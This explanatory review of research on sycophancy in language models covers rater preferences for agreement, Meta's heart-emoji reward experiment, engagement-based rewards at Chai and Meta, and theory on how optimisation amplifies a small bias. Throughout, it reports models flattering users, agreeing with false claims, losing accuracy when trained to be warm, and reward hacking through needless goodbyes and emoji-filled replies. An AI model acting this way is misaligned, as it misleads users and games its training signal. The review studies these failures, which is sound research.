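The effect of the conversation's stakes varied by dataset. From low-stakes to high-stakes claims, the margin rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. In all three datasets, the preference for validation was stronger when users seemed closed to disagreement.

The margins for narrower categories are less certain than the overall ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report only those based on more than 100 comparisons, and at that minimum size chance could shift a margin by about 13 points in either direction. The +23.4 margin would still be positive after an error that large, but the −2.3 could easily be zero. It is therefore safer to say that Community Alignment shows no preference for validating bad moral claims than to say that its annotators penalised such validation.

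### Why the studies differ

HH-RLHF is the only dataset that both teams examined, and their results on it differ less than their conclusions suggest. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the comparisons that Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded. The regression by Sharma and colleagues put the figure at no more than about 56%, with 22 other qualities held equal. Sharma and colleagues (2023) treat a preference of this size as evidence that raters help cause sycophancy, while Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026) consider the signal weak and much of it innocent.

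The studies differ mainly in how they define sycophancy. If a user left a party early because of a migraine and asks whether that was rude, a reply that begins "That sounds completely reasonable" matches the user's view, approves of the action and validates the user's feelings. All the earlier studies would therefore count it towards agreement or sycophancy, but under the Meta team's definition it is simply a good answer. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed this literature and found five main ways of measuring sycophancy, none of which checked whether the people receiving the answers perceived them as sycophantic.

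The regression holds truthfulness and other qualities constant but does not account for whether the user was right. The margins do, but they leave other differences between the answers uncontrolled. This matters most in Chatbot Arena, where the two answers usually come from different models. If the model that writes better is also more agreeable, voters who care only about the writing will produce a positive margin.

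The raters' roles may matter too. Community Alignment annotators took part in a project about differing values, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the annotators may have thought more consciously about values when judging answers than Arena voters did. That could explain why the two datasets differ so sharply on invalid moral claims, but this is a guess.

The mix of prompts can change the average margin even if raters behave identically. In HH-RLHF, the margin was 15.1 for valid claims about users' own actions and 3.4 for invalid moral claims. A dataset containing only these two kinds of claim would have an overall margin of 13.9 if valid claims outnumbered invalid ones nine to one, and 9.3 if there were equal numbers of each. The first mix would look more sycophantic, although its users were right more often.

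All of these results also depend on an AI judge. GPT-4 labelled the features in 2023, GPT-4o graded the replies for both Stanford papers, and Gemini graded them for Meta. The Meta team found the same direction of effect in all three datasets when it used two other judges. Judgements about morals are the least reliable, because a judge that labels a defensible opinion as invalid will count ordinary sympathy as sycophancy. People also find this kind of grading hard. Two annotators who checked the labels for the *Science* paper agreed 84% of the time on whether a reply explicitly approved or disapproved, but only 49% of the time once implicit approval and neutrality were also options.

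### A weak average with strong pockets

A small average preference for agreement can still matter if it is concentrated in certain kinds of prompts. If ties are as common among invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena as in the whole dataset, a margin of 23.4 points means the more agreeable answer wins about 74% of the comparisons that are not ties. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that win rate corresponds to a reward difference of 1.06, compared with 0.36 for all of Chatbot Arena and 0.10 for Community Alignment.

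A reward model reads the prompt as well as the answer, so it can learn a large bonus for agreement in moral disputes and a small one elsewhere. A developer who checked only the average would find a margin of 8.6 points and might reasonably decide the data were fine. The policy could then be accurate on factual questions but still tell people they had treated their sister well, whether or not they had. A separate reward for correctness would do little to reduce this flattery, because personal conversations have no answer that a program can check.

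The bias could also spread in the other direction. Agreeable answers may tend to win in a dataset mostly because the users are right, but the reward model may learn to reward agreement even when users are wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it in this part of their study. Testing it would mean training reward models on data with different shares of valid claims and comparing their reward gaps on false ones. If it is right, even sensible raters could produce a somewhat sycophantic reward model.

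The overall margin in favour of agreement is a poor guide to the risk of flattery. Developers would need margins broken down by whether the user was right, what the claim was about and how much depended on it. This breakdown would also show them where to rebalance the data. Even modest differences matter, because later training can enlarge them.

### How much of the finished model's sycophancy comes from raters

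Most sycophancy may not start with raters. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, studied three families of models whose developers had released a version from each stage of training: SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. They ran three sycophancy tests on each family at every stage, which gave nine comparisons of scores before and after preference training. The score rose in four of the nine, by 4.2 percentage points on average. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the models were already about as sycophantic, on average, as the finished ones. The team also searched the training data for material that activated the models' internal representation of sycophancy, and the four highest-scoring datasets for every model came from supervised fine-tuning.

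Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, examined 13 versions of models from five families. Dropping a correct answer when the user objects was largely absent from the pretrained models but present in every version with later training. On a similar test, however, Yang and colleagues found that pretrained models scored highest of any stage, between 59% and 78%. Pretrained models can barely hold a conversation, so these scores probably depend heavily on how the researchers prompted the models and which replies they discarded. Both results are compatible with fine-tuning on example answers playing a large part in the behaviour users finally see.

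Even then, raters could be partly responsible. People often write or select the example answers for fine-tuning, and their preference for agreement can influence those choices. Sharma and colleagues also found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, and argued that a reward model that strongly penalised sycophancy should have trained it out. On this view, raters are at fault for failing to remove the sycophancy, whatever its source.

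None of the three open families was trained on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings or on return visits, so they also don't cover the case of most concern for a commercial product.

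## Training a reward model on user reactions and weighting it

Meta has published an unusually detailed account of turning users' reactions into a training reward. In 2025 Han and colleagues trained a chat model partly on the heart emojis that users of the Meta AI chatbot left on its messages, then tested it on real users. Users left more hearts and the model became more cheerful, but its helpfulness score fell and it began saying goodbye for no reason. The study used Llama 3, which newer models have long since surpassed, but few companies publish such experiments.

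### Why Meta chose hearts

Meta could have rewarded other signals, including thumbs-up ratings, longer conversations and return visits. Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was plentiful, easy to read as positive or negative, and linked to long-term satisfaction. They measured satisfaction by retention, defined as whether a new user was still active 8 to 14 days after first using the product. They then used logistic regression to predict retention from the share of first-day messages that received each reaction, controlling for the number of prompts and image requests the user made that day.

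A rise of ten percentage points in the share of messages with hearts was associated with an odds ratio of 1.08 for staying. The odds ratio was 1.05 for thumbs-up and 0.93 for thumbs-down. Odds are the chance of staying divided by the chance of leaving, so if half of a group would normally stay, an odds ratio of 1.08 corresponds to 51.9% staying.

The regression is a weak basis for choosing a reward. People who leave hearts may already like the product, in which case getting someone else to leave one would not make that person stay. A ten-point change is also very large for a reaction that users give to about 0.1% of messages. The Meta model trained most heavily on hearts later raised the rate to 0.128%, and if the regression held for a change that small, the odds of staying would rise by a factor of about 1.0002. The researchers also read examples, and they admit that choosing a signal often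 begins with "vibes".

### Predicting who will leave a heart

The training data had a million examples, each containing up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest prompt, the model's reply and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for none. At the natural rate, a million messages would include only about 1,000 hearts, and a classifier could be right 99.9% of the time by never predicting one. Han and colleagues therefore raised the share of hearts to 10%. This multiplies the odds of a heart by about 111 for every message, so the predicted probabilities are far too high, but in principle the ranking of answers stays the same.

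The reward model, built on Llama 3 8B, estimates the probability that a user will react to an answer with a heart. Its training data contained no pairs of answers, because a user sees only one answer and either reacts or doesn't. A heart could be a response to that answer, to the conversation before it or to nothing in particular. To estimate how much the lack of pairs reduces accuracy, the researchers took Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, kept one answer from each pair at random and labelled it as accepted or rejected. A model trained on these single answers was only about 3% less accurate at predicting which of two answers people preferred. That test was easier than real use, though, because Anthropic's crowdworkers had judged every pair they saw and compared the two answers directly.

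On new conversations, the reward model scored a message with a heart above one without a heart 85% of the time. Ten earlier versions of Meta's chat model also answered the same 10,000 prompts, and each version's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts it had produced in live tests. With only ten versions, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.80 to 0.99, but even the low end is a strong correlation.

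None of those ten versions had been trained directly on hearts, so the correlation is weak evidence of how well the score predicts hearts for a policy trained to raise it. In the two versions that were, the average score rose by 18% and 33%, while hearts rose by 9.7% and 28% respectively. The score correctly predicted an increase both times but overstated its size.

Users rarely give a heart to a refusal, so the heart reward model sometimes penalised valid ones. Filtering the data with a simple safety classifier helped only slightly, so the researchers left those examples in and relied on a separate safety reward. More importantly for sycophancy, they found that the heart model seemed poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones. It gave high scores to emotional, encouraging replies, such as one containing "Keep shining your light!", and many of these replies were farewells.

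### How weights combine several rewards

Meta trained three versions of Llama 3 70B, which it called baseline (with a weight of 0 on hearts), moderate (0.1) and aggressive (0.3). All three also used a helpfulness reward weighted at 0.7 and a safety reward weighted at 0.3, both trained on annotators' comparisons.

A reward weight is the factor that sets how much one reward counts against the others. According to *SAW* (2026), a paper on training language models with several rewards, the standard method is to add up the rewards with fixed weights:

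$$r_{\text{total}} = \sum_k w_k r_k$$

Suppose a user makes a false claim, and one answer corrects it while another agrees with it. The scores below are invented. The totals use a helpfulness weight of 0.7 and leave out safety, on which the two answers are equal.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Hearts | Total with hearts at 0 | Total with hearts at 0.1 | Total with hearts at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
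| Corrects the user | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Agrees with the user | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.96 |

The correction leads by 0.4 on helpfulness, which is worth 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 after weighting. The agreeing answer leads by 1.6 on hearts, so it scores higher overall when the weight on hearts exceeds 0.28 / 1.6 = 0.175.

The weight at which the agreeing answer wins varies by prompt. If annotators had preferred the correction by only 0.1 on helpfulness, the agreeing answer would win once the weight on hearts exceeded 0.044. If annotators already preferred agreement, as Chatbot Arena voters often did in moral disputes, the agreeing answer would win even if hearts had no weight. Raising the weight therefore reverses the result on some prompts and does no visible damage on others.

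The weight also means little unless the scale of the score it multiplies is known. Doubling every heart score in the example doesn't change which answers users like, but it lowers the tipping point from 0.175 to 0.0875. At a weight of 0.1, the agreeing answer would then score higher, by 0.78 to 0.74. Meta's weights of 0.7 and 0.1 therefore don't show that helpfulness counted seven times as much as hearts.

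Between the baseline and aggressive versions, Meta's average heart score rose by 0.0072 and its average helpfulness score fell by 0.25. In a simple weighted sum, with 0.3 on the heart score and 0.7 on helpfulness, the gain would be worth about 0.002 and the loss 0.175, so training on that sum would have discouraged the change that took place.

Before weighting the rewards, developers can put them on a common scale. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), the training code takes each of two bonus rewards, subtracts its average and divides by its standard deviation, so that both contribute comparably whatever their original size. But *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026) points out that dividing each reward by its own spread changes its effective weight and can change which answer ranks highest. For example, if users would like four answers to a physics question almost equally, standardising the scores for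 each prompt separately will make tiny differences in predicted hearts among them count as much as large differences among replies to a lonely user.

### Separate prompts for separate rewards

The worked sum simplifies what Meta did. Han and colleagues paired each reward model with its own set of prompts, which were instruction and reasoning tasks for helpfulness, adversarial requests for safety, and real user messages for hearts. The policy generated four answers to each prompt, and they updated it on the best-scoring one, with a penalty for drifting from the base policy. Only one reward model therefore scored each answer, and the weights set the balance between tasks rather than between helpfulness and hearts within an answer.

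This could make agreement harder to restrain. In the worked sum, the correction's helpfulness score keeps it ahead until the weight on hearts exceeds 0.175. On a prompt that only the heart model scores, the agreeing answer wins at any weight above zero. The policy is then restrained only by the drift penalty and by whatever carries over from training on the helpfulness prompts. Experiments are needed to measure how well that training transfers to a user with a false belief, since the weights alone don't determine it.

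### What the heart reward changed

Meta tested each version on at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users. The table combines the live results with scores on fixed sets of test prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million messages | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
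| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The reported 9.7% and 28% gains in hearts amount to about 97 and 280 more hearts per million messages. The confidence interval for the moderate version runs from 7 to 187 more hearts per million. Han and colleagues treated every prompt as independent, although one person can send many, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

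The reported helpfulness losses of 4% and 16% depend on the arbitrary zero point of the reward score, so the differences of 0.07 and 0.25 points are more informative. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, annotators would prefer an answer with a 0.07-point lead about 52% of the time and one with a 0.25-point lead about 56% of the time. The loss per answer is modest, but it applies to a very large number of answers.

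Tone changed most visibly, with replies becoming more positive and using more exclamation marks, while their average length changed by no more than 2%. In one comparison, when a user said their day was going badly, the baseline reply ended by asking what was on their mind, whereas the reply with the higher heart score added that tough times are temporary and offered a list of resources. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

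The goodbyes are an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its measured reward in a way its designers did not want. Users often leave a heart as they end a chat, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. Training turned this pattern into a habit of saying goodbye. In one conversation, a user typed gibberish several times, and the aggressive version said goodbye after each message.

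Yet these farewells can't explain most of the gain. If unprompted goodbyes earn hearts at twice the average rate, as natural ones do, then using "bye" in about 2.1% more replies, as the aggressive version did, would raise hearts by about 2%, not 28%. The rest presumably came from the warmer tone and other friendly closings. Banning the word would therefore remove the most obvious symptom but leave most of the effect in place.

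The largest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

Han and colleagues did not directly measure sycophancy, such as whether the heart-trained versions agreed more often with false claims or praised poor work. Those versions may only have become more cheerful. There is still reason to suspect sycophancy, because the heart model rewarded factual accuracy only slightly and the helpfulness score fell as the heart model's weight rose. Meta could have largely answered the question by testing its three versions, which differed only in one weight, on a standard set of false claims.

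### Does a warmer tone cost accuracy?

A cheerful tone would be fairly harmless if it didn't change the content. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether it does, using five models ranging from a small Llama to GPT-4o. They told GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style while preserving the meaning and the facts. They then fine-tuned the five models on the rewrites and compared each with its original version on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

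The warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average than the originals'. The increase was largest on medical questions, at 8.6 points, and smallest on trivia, at 4.9. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above these averages. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a false belief. Apart from the smallest one, the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests would probably have missed the problem.

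Fine-tuning of any kind can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, which makes warmth a much likelier cause than the training procedure. The warm models also wrote shorter replies, but their error rates were still 7.0 points higher after adjusting for length. Instructing the original models to be warm had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

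It is unclear how the harm arose. The models may have learned from human writing that warm people avoid contradicting others, in which case training them to write warmly would also have taught them to avoid contradiction. Or the rewrites may have softened some facts despite the instructions, which the researchers could have missed because they checked only a random sample of 50. Under either explanation, a single reply can still be both warm and accurate, although training a model on warm replies may make it less accurate. In the experiment with Reddit comments, a language model made replies more receptive and kept the verdict almost every time.

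Meta's hearts experiment used reinforcement learning rather than fine-tuning on rewritten replies, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Bhattacharjee and colleagues provide a closer comparison. They trained a small Llama model with an AI judge whose rubrics either emphasised or suppressed values such as supportiveness and empathy. The rubrics that emphasised these values led to 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement. They deliberately chose values likely to favour sycophancy, so the result shows that the mechanism can work but does not estimate how much it matters in products.

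If warmth alone can lower accuracy, a reward based on hearts could make a model more sycophantic even if users gave hearts for a friendly tone and never for being agreed with.

### When approval and time spent pull apart

Meta's results suggest that engagement signals can conflict. A model that says goodbye and asks fewer questions collects more hearts, but it probably also shortens conversations. A reward for conversation length would discourage that behavior.

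The companion app Chai, where people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures, tried rewarding conversation length and other user behaviour two years earlier. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) labelled each reply by what the user did next and trained small reward models to predict the label. They then had the chatbot write four replies each time and sent the user the one with the highest score, without using reinforcement learning.

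In a 30-day trial with new users, the team compared three reward models with a baseline that used none. The first model predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, the second whether the user would accept the reply without regenerating it, and the third whether both would happen.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users still active on day 30 |
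|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Rewarding the avoidance of unwanted replies hardly lengthened conversations but kept about twice as many extra users as rewarding continuation did, though the margins of error on the retention figures are about 4.5 points. Irvine and colleagues had assumed that captivated users both talk for longer and come back more often, but conversation length was a poor stand-in for retention, even on an app built for entertainment. They measured neither accuracy nor sycophancy, so the trial can't show which of these rewards would produce more flattery.

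In the experiment with star ratings, about 84% of ratings were the maximum of four stars. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, which is within the margin of error, while one that predicted three stars or more lengthened them by 9.8%. This suggests that the ratings were more useful for learning to avoid bad replies than for learning to produce the best ones.

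### Learning from complaints

Other researchers have since had some success with complaints. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) built a reward model from the messages ChatGPT users in the WildChat collection wrote after reading an answer. Complaints again outnumbered praise (17% of messages against 1%). A language model sorted the clearer cases into four levels, from outright rejection to explicit satisfaction, which produced 186,000 training examples.

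The resulting reward model did well where Meta's heart model was weak. On a set of hard comparisons designed to mislead a model that judges by style, its larger version picked the better answer 69.7% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight established reward models. It did worse than several of them on another common test. The contrast with hearts makes sense because a user's complaint that the code doesn't run is evidence about whether the answer was correct, whereas a user may leave a heart only because they enjoyed the conversation.

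Complaints are also biased, because people complain even when a model rightly refuses a request. Peng and colleagues used a language model to find such complaints and corrected 572 of the 186,000 labels. With the corrections, their smaller reward model preferred a proper refusal 90.4% of the time, up from 28.5% without them. But when the request was harmless, it preferred the helpful answer only 72.0% of the time, down from 97.0%.

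The same bias should affect corrections of false beliefs, because a user who is sure of a false belief will object to being corrected, and the objection will look like evidence of a bad answer. Peng and colleagues did not test for this. Jin and colleagues, who also train models on users' written replies, expect much larger gains from a deployed model that updates continually on its own conversations. Continual updates would leave less time to find mislabelled complaints before they affected the next version.

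### Production systems since 2025

Companies still use engagement signals, though not always as a direct training reward like the one OpenAI built from thumbs ratings in 2025. In 2026 the Chinese social platform RedNote used engagement in live traffic to evaluate a search assistant that it had trained on several rewards. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) reports gains on all the main engagement measures and interprets them as a sign that users needed fewer repeat searches. Less back-and-forth can therefore count as success for a search engine, although it counted as failure in Chai's trial.

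The problem is harder for role-play apps because their users come for the conversation itself. MiniMax, which develops role-play models, relied until mid-2024 on how long users stayed with the product, how much time they spent on it and how many turns their conversations lasted. The company found that tests often took a week or more and that long-standing users were slow to change their habits. These complaints are about the speed and clarity of the tests and don't address the risk that the winning model might flatter users.

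*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, much larger Meta project that produced 15 successive versions of a social chat model for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from annotators' rankings of how engaging replies were. The team also trained models to predict hearts, thumbs and whether the user would write again within ten minutes, but concluded that these predictions were unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning.

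The reasons Nie and colleagues give closely match the results of the hearts experiment. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries such as "have a good night" are common. They also skipped the clarifying questions and reacted to the final answer, so the thumbs model favoured long answers over questions. The ratio of positive to negative ratings varied widely between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could predict ratings from the type of conversation without judging the reply. It could also use a user's earlier good mood to predict them. Nie and colleagues compare the bias towards endings with ChatGPT's sycophancy. Although wishing someone good night isn't unearned praise, a reward model that learns to score pleasantries highly because of their timing could learn to do the same with compliments.

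They kept two of the signals, thumbs-up and continuation, for a more limited use. The system generates several replies to a prompt, predictions of these signals help rank them, and the best replies go into the next round of fine-tuning. This puts less pressure on the policy than a direct reward would, but users' approval still influences which examples the model learns from.

Engagement also remained the goal throughout the project. Seven of the eight versions released after launch increased it in week-long A/B tests. The largest increases were 8.8% in how regularly people used the product and 19.4% in how much they used it when they did. Over the project, the share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, and preachy replies became rarer. Nie and colleagues do not list agreement with false claims among their metrics for monitoring replies. The seventh version scored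 much lower than the Llama model it came from on two standard tests, with 50.5% against 68.0% in mathematics and 66.6% against 86.0% in programming. The team accepted some such losses because the product was meant for conversation.

The twelfth version went wrong even by the project's own standard. A reward model trained on user traffic scored its replies above those of the previous version in 70.7% of comparisons, the highest win rate in the series. But real users used it 2.9% less, and its replies had filled up with emojis. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had optimised too hard against a reward model that was no longer reliable for such replies, and from then on treated any win rate above 65% as a warning.

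## How optimisation enlarges a small bias towards agreement

If raters choose the answer that agrees with a false claim 55% of the time, a policy trained on their choices can agree much more often than that. Reinforcement learning shifts probability towards higher-scoring answers rather than matching the raters' split, and it stops only when the penalty for moving away from the base policy outweighs the extra reward. Shapira and colleagues worked out how much this process increases agreement and when it reduces it instead.

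### The policy that training aims for

Their β, the optimisation pressure, is one divided by the weight on the drift penalty, so a β of 10 means a weight of 0.1. For each prompt *x*, exactly one policy gives the best trade-off between reward and penalty:

$$\pi^*_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z_x(\beta)}$$

An answer's new probability is its probability under the base policy multiplied by *e* to the power of β times its reward, then divided by *Z*, the sum of these products over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to one. The exponential comes from the logarithm in the drift penalty. If the base policy never gives an answer, its probability stays at zero however high its reward. Real training algorithms only approximate this policy, and only if they run almost to convergence.

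Suppose all answers that agree with a false claim get the same reward, and all corrections get a reward 0.20 lower, the gap that a 55% preference produces. Training then multiplies the odds of agreeing (the chance of agreeing divided by the chance of correcting) by *e*<sup>0.20β</sup>. A base policy that agrees 30% of the time starts with odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. At β = 5 the multiplier is 2.72, so the odds rise to 1.16 and the policy agrees 54% of the time. At β = 10 the multiplier is 7.39 and the policy agrees 76% of the time.

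The raters' odds were 0.55/0.45, or 1.22, and the multiplier is 1.22 to the power of β. A β of 10 therefore applies the raters' slight bias ten times, multiplying by 1.22 each time.

Only the product of β and the reward gap matters, so a developer can reach the same policy with a small gap and a large β or a large gap and a small β. Reward weights affect the policy by changing the gap. In the invented example where the correction led by 0.4 on helpfulness and trailed by 1.6 on hearts, the total reward gap in favour of agreement was −0.12 with a weight of 0.1 on hearts and +0.20 with a weight of 0.3. If the starting policy agreed 30% of the time and β were 10, the trained policy would agree 11% of the time with the first weight and 76% with the second.

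### The covariance result

Rewards are never exactly equal within each group, and the general theorem doesn't need them to be. Let *g* be any measure of behaviour, for example 1 if an answer agrees with the false claim and 0 if it corrects it. Shapira and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*_\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big(g,\, e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z_x(\beta)}$$

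The left side is the change in how often the behaviour occurs. The covariance on the right is positive when its two quantities tend to be high together. So training makes a behaviour more common exactly when the base policy's answers that show it have a higher *e*<sup>βr</sup>, on average, than its other answers. The theorem applies to exclamation marks and needless goodbyes as well as agreement.

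For a yes-or-no behaviour the formula becomes easier to read. If *p* is the base policy's rate of agreement, and *m*<sub>agree</sub> and *m*<sub>correct</sub> are the averages of *e*<sup>βr</sup> within the two groups, the change is

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,\big(m_{\text{agree}} - m_{\text{correct}}\big)}{Z_x(\beta)}$$

Under weak pressure, *e*<sup>βr</sup> is close to 1 + β*r*, and agreement changes by roughly β × *p*(1 − *p*) × the reward gap. With β at 1 and the numbers above, the change is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.20, or 4.2 percentage points; the exact figure is 4.4. The reward gap is worth measuring because, when the pressure is weak enough, its sign shows whether agreement will rise or fall. The theorem guarantees that this holds over some range of weak pressures but doesn't give the width of that range, which is very narrow in some of the cases below.

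### Policies that already know the answer

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when the base policy gives the two kinds of answer equally often, and close to zero when it nearly always gives the same kind. The table shows the effect of the 0.20 gap for different starting values of *p*, again assuming equal rewards within each group.

| Base policy agrees | Trained policy at β = 5 | Trained policy at β = 10 |
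|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 6.9% |
| 10% | 23% | 45% |
| 30% | 54% | 76% |
| 50% | 73% | 88% |

Shapira and colleagues conclude that confidence effectively eliminates the amplification. This holds at a given optimisation pressure if the policy is confident enough, but the protection is limited. After training at β = 10, the policy in the first row still agrees with the falsehood seven times as often as before training, and at β ≈ 23 it would agree half the time.

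The confidence must also hold when the user has stated the false claim. By that measure, Claude 1.3 was not confident at all, because it nearly always backed down when challenged. The starting rate depends on pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, so those stages partly determine how much damage a biased reward can do.

A similar pattern appears with automatic checkers. *Rate or Fate?* analyses training with rewards from a program that marks answers right or wrong but makes mistakes. The policy improves if the program accepts a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones, and gets worse if it accepts a smaller share. In both cases the change slows as the policy approaches certainty.

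### Why a majority of raters does not settle the direction

The reward gap comes only from raters' choices between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. For each such pair, the share of raters who choose the agreeing answer, converted to log-odds, gives the Bradley-Terry reward difference. If raters' choices fit the model exactly, the average of these differences equals the reward gap.

Log-odds grow without limit as a preference approaches unanimity. A 55% preference has log-odds of 0.20 and a 99% preference has log-odds of 4.6, so a few lopsided comparisons can outweigh many close ones. Suppose nine out of ten agreeing answers beat the corrections 60% of the time, and the tenth is so fawning that raters choose it only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of all comparisons, but the reward gap still favours correction, because 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 4.595 is −0.09. Shapira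 and colleagues prove that the reward gap can favour correction however large the majority for agreement is.

The average reward gap can favour agreement even when raters prefer correction overall. For example, if corrections usually win 60% of the time but one in ten is so rude that almost all raters reject it, the gap favours agreement by 0.09.

In the first case, the fawning answers lower the average reward for agreement, but training soon makes them very rare, and the agreeing answers that remain are the ones raters liked. The effect on agreement therefore reverses once β passes about 0.1. At β = 5, a policy that began by agreeing 30% of the time would agree 75% of the time, despite a reward gap of −0.09. The majority preference among raters would have predicted this increase better than the average reward did.

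The fitted reward can favour correction even when raters favour agreement on average, if their choices don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that a single score per answer can explain every comparison. Shapira and colleagues construct an example with four answers and inconsistent preferences among them. The average log-odds favour agreement by 0.32, but the best-fitting scores favour correction by 0.07. They also prove that a small enough misfit can't cause this reversal. If every preference between an agreeing and a correcting answer lies between 10% and 90%, both among raters and in the fitted model, average log-odds of 0.20 guarantee a positive reward gap as long as the model's predictions are off by less than 1.8 percentage points on average, which is a demanding standard for a reward model trained on real people's choices.

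### Rare answers with very high scores

High-scoring outliers matter more than low-scoring ones because the exponential magnifies them as optimisation pressure rises. The next table shows three invented cases, all starting from a base policy that agrees 30% of the time.

| Rewards | β = 5 | β = 10 | β = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing answers 0.2, corrections 0 | 54% | 76% | 90% |
| The same, but one correction in 100 scores 0.6 | 49% | 39% | 9% |
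| Corrections 0.2, agreeing answers 0, but one agreeing answer in 100 scores 0.6 | 16% | 23% | 64% |

In the second case the reward gap is still +0.19, and agreement rises at first. With further optimisation, excellent corrections, which were rare at first, come to dominate the policy's responses, and it ends up far less sycophantic than it began.

The third case is worrying because a developer who measured its reward gap of −0.19 would expect training to reduce sycophancy, and a check partway through would seem to confirm this. With further optimisation, however, the policy learns to give the one kind of agreeing answer that scores very well, and gives it most of the time. The Anthropic team was looking for this kind of answer when it searched through 4,096 versions of each sycophantic reply.

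It is hard to say how often this happens in practice. Shapira and colleagues plotted the scores for three randomly chosen prompts and found them skewed to varying degrees. A developer who wants to know whether strong optimisation will favour agreement or correction should therefore compare the highest-scoring answers of each kind, as well as the averages.

### Choosing the best of several answers

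A developer can also use a reward model without reinforcement learning, through best-of-*N* selection: the base policy writes *N* answers, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Chai's trial and Meta's hearts experiment both used this method with four answers.

Best-of-*N* sampling picks the highest-scoring of *N* answers, so only the order of the scores matters. If every agreeing answer scores higher than every correction, however small the gap, the chosen answer agrees whenever at least one of the *N* does. With a base policy that agrees 30% of the time, the probability that the chosen answer agrees is 1 − 0.7<sup>4</sup>, or 76%, for *N* = 4 and 99.7% for *N* = 16.

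Scores normally overlap, since answers also differ in length, clarity and much else. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a gap of 0.20 raises agreement under best-of-four from 30% to only about 34%. So the same reward gap and the same *N* can produce a tiny shift or a huge one, depending on how much else the reward model responds to. Shapira and colleagues give an exact formula for this too:

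$$\text{change in agreement} = N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big(g,\, U^{N-1}\big)$$

Here *U* is the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher than the given answer. Raising *U* to a high power puts almost all the weight on the highest-scoring answers, so a large *N* makes selection sensitive to outliers, much as a large β does.

Training on the selected answers and then selecting again compounds the effect. If agreeing answers always scored higher and nothing limited the policy's drift, one round of best-of-four would raise their share from 30% to 76%, and a second would raise it to 99.7%. Meta's procedure included a drift penalty, which would slow this increase.

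### Tests on public reward models

To see how common positive reward gaps are, Shapira and colleagues added user pressure to factual questions from existing collections, mostly trivia and popular misconceptions. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer. For example, the user asked whether muscle can turn into fat and added, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In others the user challenged the model's first answer with the same objection the Anthropic team used.

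A model wrote 128 answers to each prompt, 64 under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, with roughly 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, scored the answers. Agreeing received a higher average reward than correcting on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an answer than when the user suggested one.

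These reward models favoured the correction on most prompts. But the overall effect also depends on the size of each reward gap and on how unsure the policy is. A few prompts with large gaps in favour of agreement could outweigh many where the correction scored slightly higher.

The researchers next divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-*N* selection to a different model's answers. As *N* grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts with a positive gap and fell on those with a negative one, as the theory predicts. This test is fairly easy to pass, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the answers. But it does show that gaps measured on answers written to instructions carry over to answers another model writes without those instructions, which was far from certain.

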